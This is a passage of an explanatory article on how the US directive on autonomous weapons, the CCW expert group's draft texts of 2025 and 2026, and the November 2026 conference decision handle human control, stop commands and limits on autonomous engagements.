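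### The ordered revision and the new targeting doctrine

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a period that ended by late September. It is unclear whether a new version has taken effect, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. Even a small edit could matter. If "obtain" became "seek" again, for example, a weapon might be able to satisfy the rule by sending a request for input that no operator received.

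US targeting doctrine from April 2026 envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it, but the Pentagon has stated that a human stays in the loop. These descriptions seem to conflict if "in the loop" means that the weapon waits for approval, because a monitored system continues unless the person intervenes. They are compatible if AI initiates only steps such as moving a sensor or proposing a target, and a person still approves the use of force. They are also compatible if the Pentagon counts a person who approved a whole group of targets beforehand as in the loop.

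The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets by themselves. It doesn't require a human in the loop in the stricter sense. The Pentagon's statement may describe its current practice accurately, but officials could change that practice without changing the directive. "Monitoring" is an even weaker assurance, since it doesn't imply that the person watching could stop anything in time.

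### The Geneva text of December 2025

The international discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS. From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks.

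The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, includes most of the hard limits that engineers might want. Under the text, states should limit a weapon's autonomous engagements by type of target, duration, geographical scope and number, and ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

A limit on the number of engagements comes closest to requiring fresh confirmation. If a weapon may attack four targets by itself, somebody has to decide whether it can attack a fifth. Norway's delegate later said that capping engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" was a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. But the text doesn't suggest a number, so even a limit of a thousand engagements would count.

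Under the provision on stopping, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of "and/or", a weapon that deactivates itself doesn't need a stop command. A munition without one that searches for two and a half hours and then destroys itself would comply. If its operators learned after ten minutes that they had sent it to the wrong area, they would have to wait up to 140 minutes for it to finish.

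A weapon with a stop command but no timer would also comply, and it could continue if an enemy jammed the link. Requiring both a timer and a stop command would close both gaps, but it would rule out some weapons that can't carry both, such as a small missile with no radio receiver. A compromise would be to require both only for weapons that operate for longer than a few minutes, because a long search gives people time to discover a mistake and an enemy time to cut the link.

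"Timely" has no fixed meaning either. A few seconds' delay matters far more with a gun like Phalanx than with a drone that attacks once every ten minutes. The word has a definite meaning only once someone has decided how much unwanted force is tolerable.

The December text uses "should" for all these measures and keeps firmer language for rules that mostly restate existing law, such as the prohibition on attacking civilians. One of those rules could still make limits compulsory in practice, because it prohibits using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. A weapon with no restriction on time or area might well break that rule. But governments would have to go back to Article 57 to find out what the law requires, and they disagree about that article.

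### What changed before September 2026

The chair circulated a draft report in July. The ICRC welcomed most of it in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but objected that it no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army uses to carry troops but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become civilian during a long search, so the restriction would have reduced the danger from out-of-date approvals.

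During the group's final week, the chair proposed a version that left out the reference to the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered the idea, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. That was a sensible request, because an engineer can build a counter that stops a weapon after four targets, whereas "scale" doesn't give a specific limit to build. It's unclear from the debate whether the group restored the reference before adopting its report, or whether it kept "and/or".

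Another change turned "human judgement and control" into "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate had complained that readers might take the original phrase as a single idea requiring continuing human control over the weapon. Pakistan's delegate objected that putting "control" first, without "human", might suggest that a machine could control itself. Governments used the new order when they discussed the final text, which suggests that Israel's side won this point.

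They also disagreed about whether the listed measures were obligations. Israel wanted the introduction to state that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations, while the ICRC called them a minimum that should apply to every autonomous weapon. Norway supported the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That ambiguity may have been diplomatically useful, but a weapons designer cannot tell from the wording whether the measures are compulsory.

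On the last day, the chair clarified that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose, according to another United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen and a category within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category counts as autonomous, which closely matches the US directive.

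The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair had circulated a revised draft only the day before, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The chair called the result monumental. Both descriptions could be fair, since the group had never before agreed on such a full set of elements.

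### Which rules set a number

None of these rules fixes how quickly a weapon has to stop, or how much force it may deliver before it does.

| Rule | Number | Duty to design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | None | Disputed | Binding on parties to the Protocol |
| US directive, 2012 | Commander sets the time | Terminate or seek input; no new targets after a lost link for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Replaced in 2023 |
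| US directive, 2023 | Commander sets the time and area | Terminate or obtain input | US policy, with a revision ordered in 2026 |
| Geneva text, December 2025 | None | Timely deactivation, self-deactivation or both | Draft recommendation |

By this test, the US directive is the strongest of these rules, though it is only one country's policy. It requires designers to build in a particular response, and investigators can compare what a weapon did with what its commander intended. That comparison works best if the commander wrote down the limits before activating the weapon, which the clause on stopping doesn't require.

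Countries can agree on numerical limits when they want to, as they did in the protocol on mines, which specifies how many scattered mines may still work after 30 and 120 days. A manufacturer can test a batch of similar mines by counting the ones that fail to deactivate. Autonomous weapons vary much more, from guns that fire 75 rounds a second to drones that attack once, so a limit in seconds that suited one would be unsuitable for another. A limit on the rounds fired or targets attacked after a stop command would work better across different weapons, though governments would still need different figures for a ship's gun and a drone over a town.

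Even the ICRC does not ask for universal numerical limits. Its delegate defended the Geneva measures partly because they set no precise limit on the area or time in which a weapon may operate. This flexibility probably made agreement easier, but a treaty based on these measures could be legally binding and still let each government decide how long a delay is acceptable.

### Positions on continuing human control

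Even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted stronger wording, accepted that human control need not be constant or direct. The main disagreement is whether people must be able to act on a weapon after activating it, and whether a treaty should require that.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. Its delegate told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A short flight over an empty area might meet that standard without a stop command, but a long search near civilians probably wouldn't, because their movements could change the weapon's effects after launch.

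Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, makes the broader demand of "meaningful human control". According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control, and treats the user's understanding of how the system works as a key part of it. The experience of the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 shows that this understanding is necessary. But a user who understands a weapon may still be unable to stop it, and engineers can't test for "meaningful" control until the term is defined more exactly.

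The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, as Reuters reported in ThePrint in March 2026. Pakistan's delegate described an American proposal under which people would give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. The proposal resembles Israel's position and would allow a weapon that nobody can stop after launch if those earlier measures were good enough.

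Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide the form of that control. He saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could have significant advantages under the law of armed conflict. A precise weapon may cause less harm than an inaccurate one, but if every state chooses its own form of control, outsiders cannot check whether Russia is keeping its commitment to control.

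Türkiye joined the consensus in September, accepting the same text as the ICRC's supporters, but on the explicit understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Its delegate added that Türkiye was not a party to Additional Protocol I, and that agreeing to the text didn't mean accepting the Protocol's rules as customary law.

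### The decision of November 2026

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

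The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. A news report quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

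The decision goes further than another round of discussion because the group now has to produce an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a binding protocol in 2028. In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly supported a call for negotiations, and the ICRC has urged governments to find a way to act on it. Those states could negotiate a stricter treaty outside the convention, perhaps one that required a working stop command, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.
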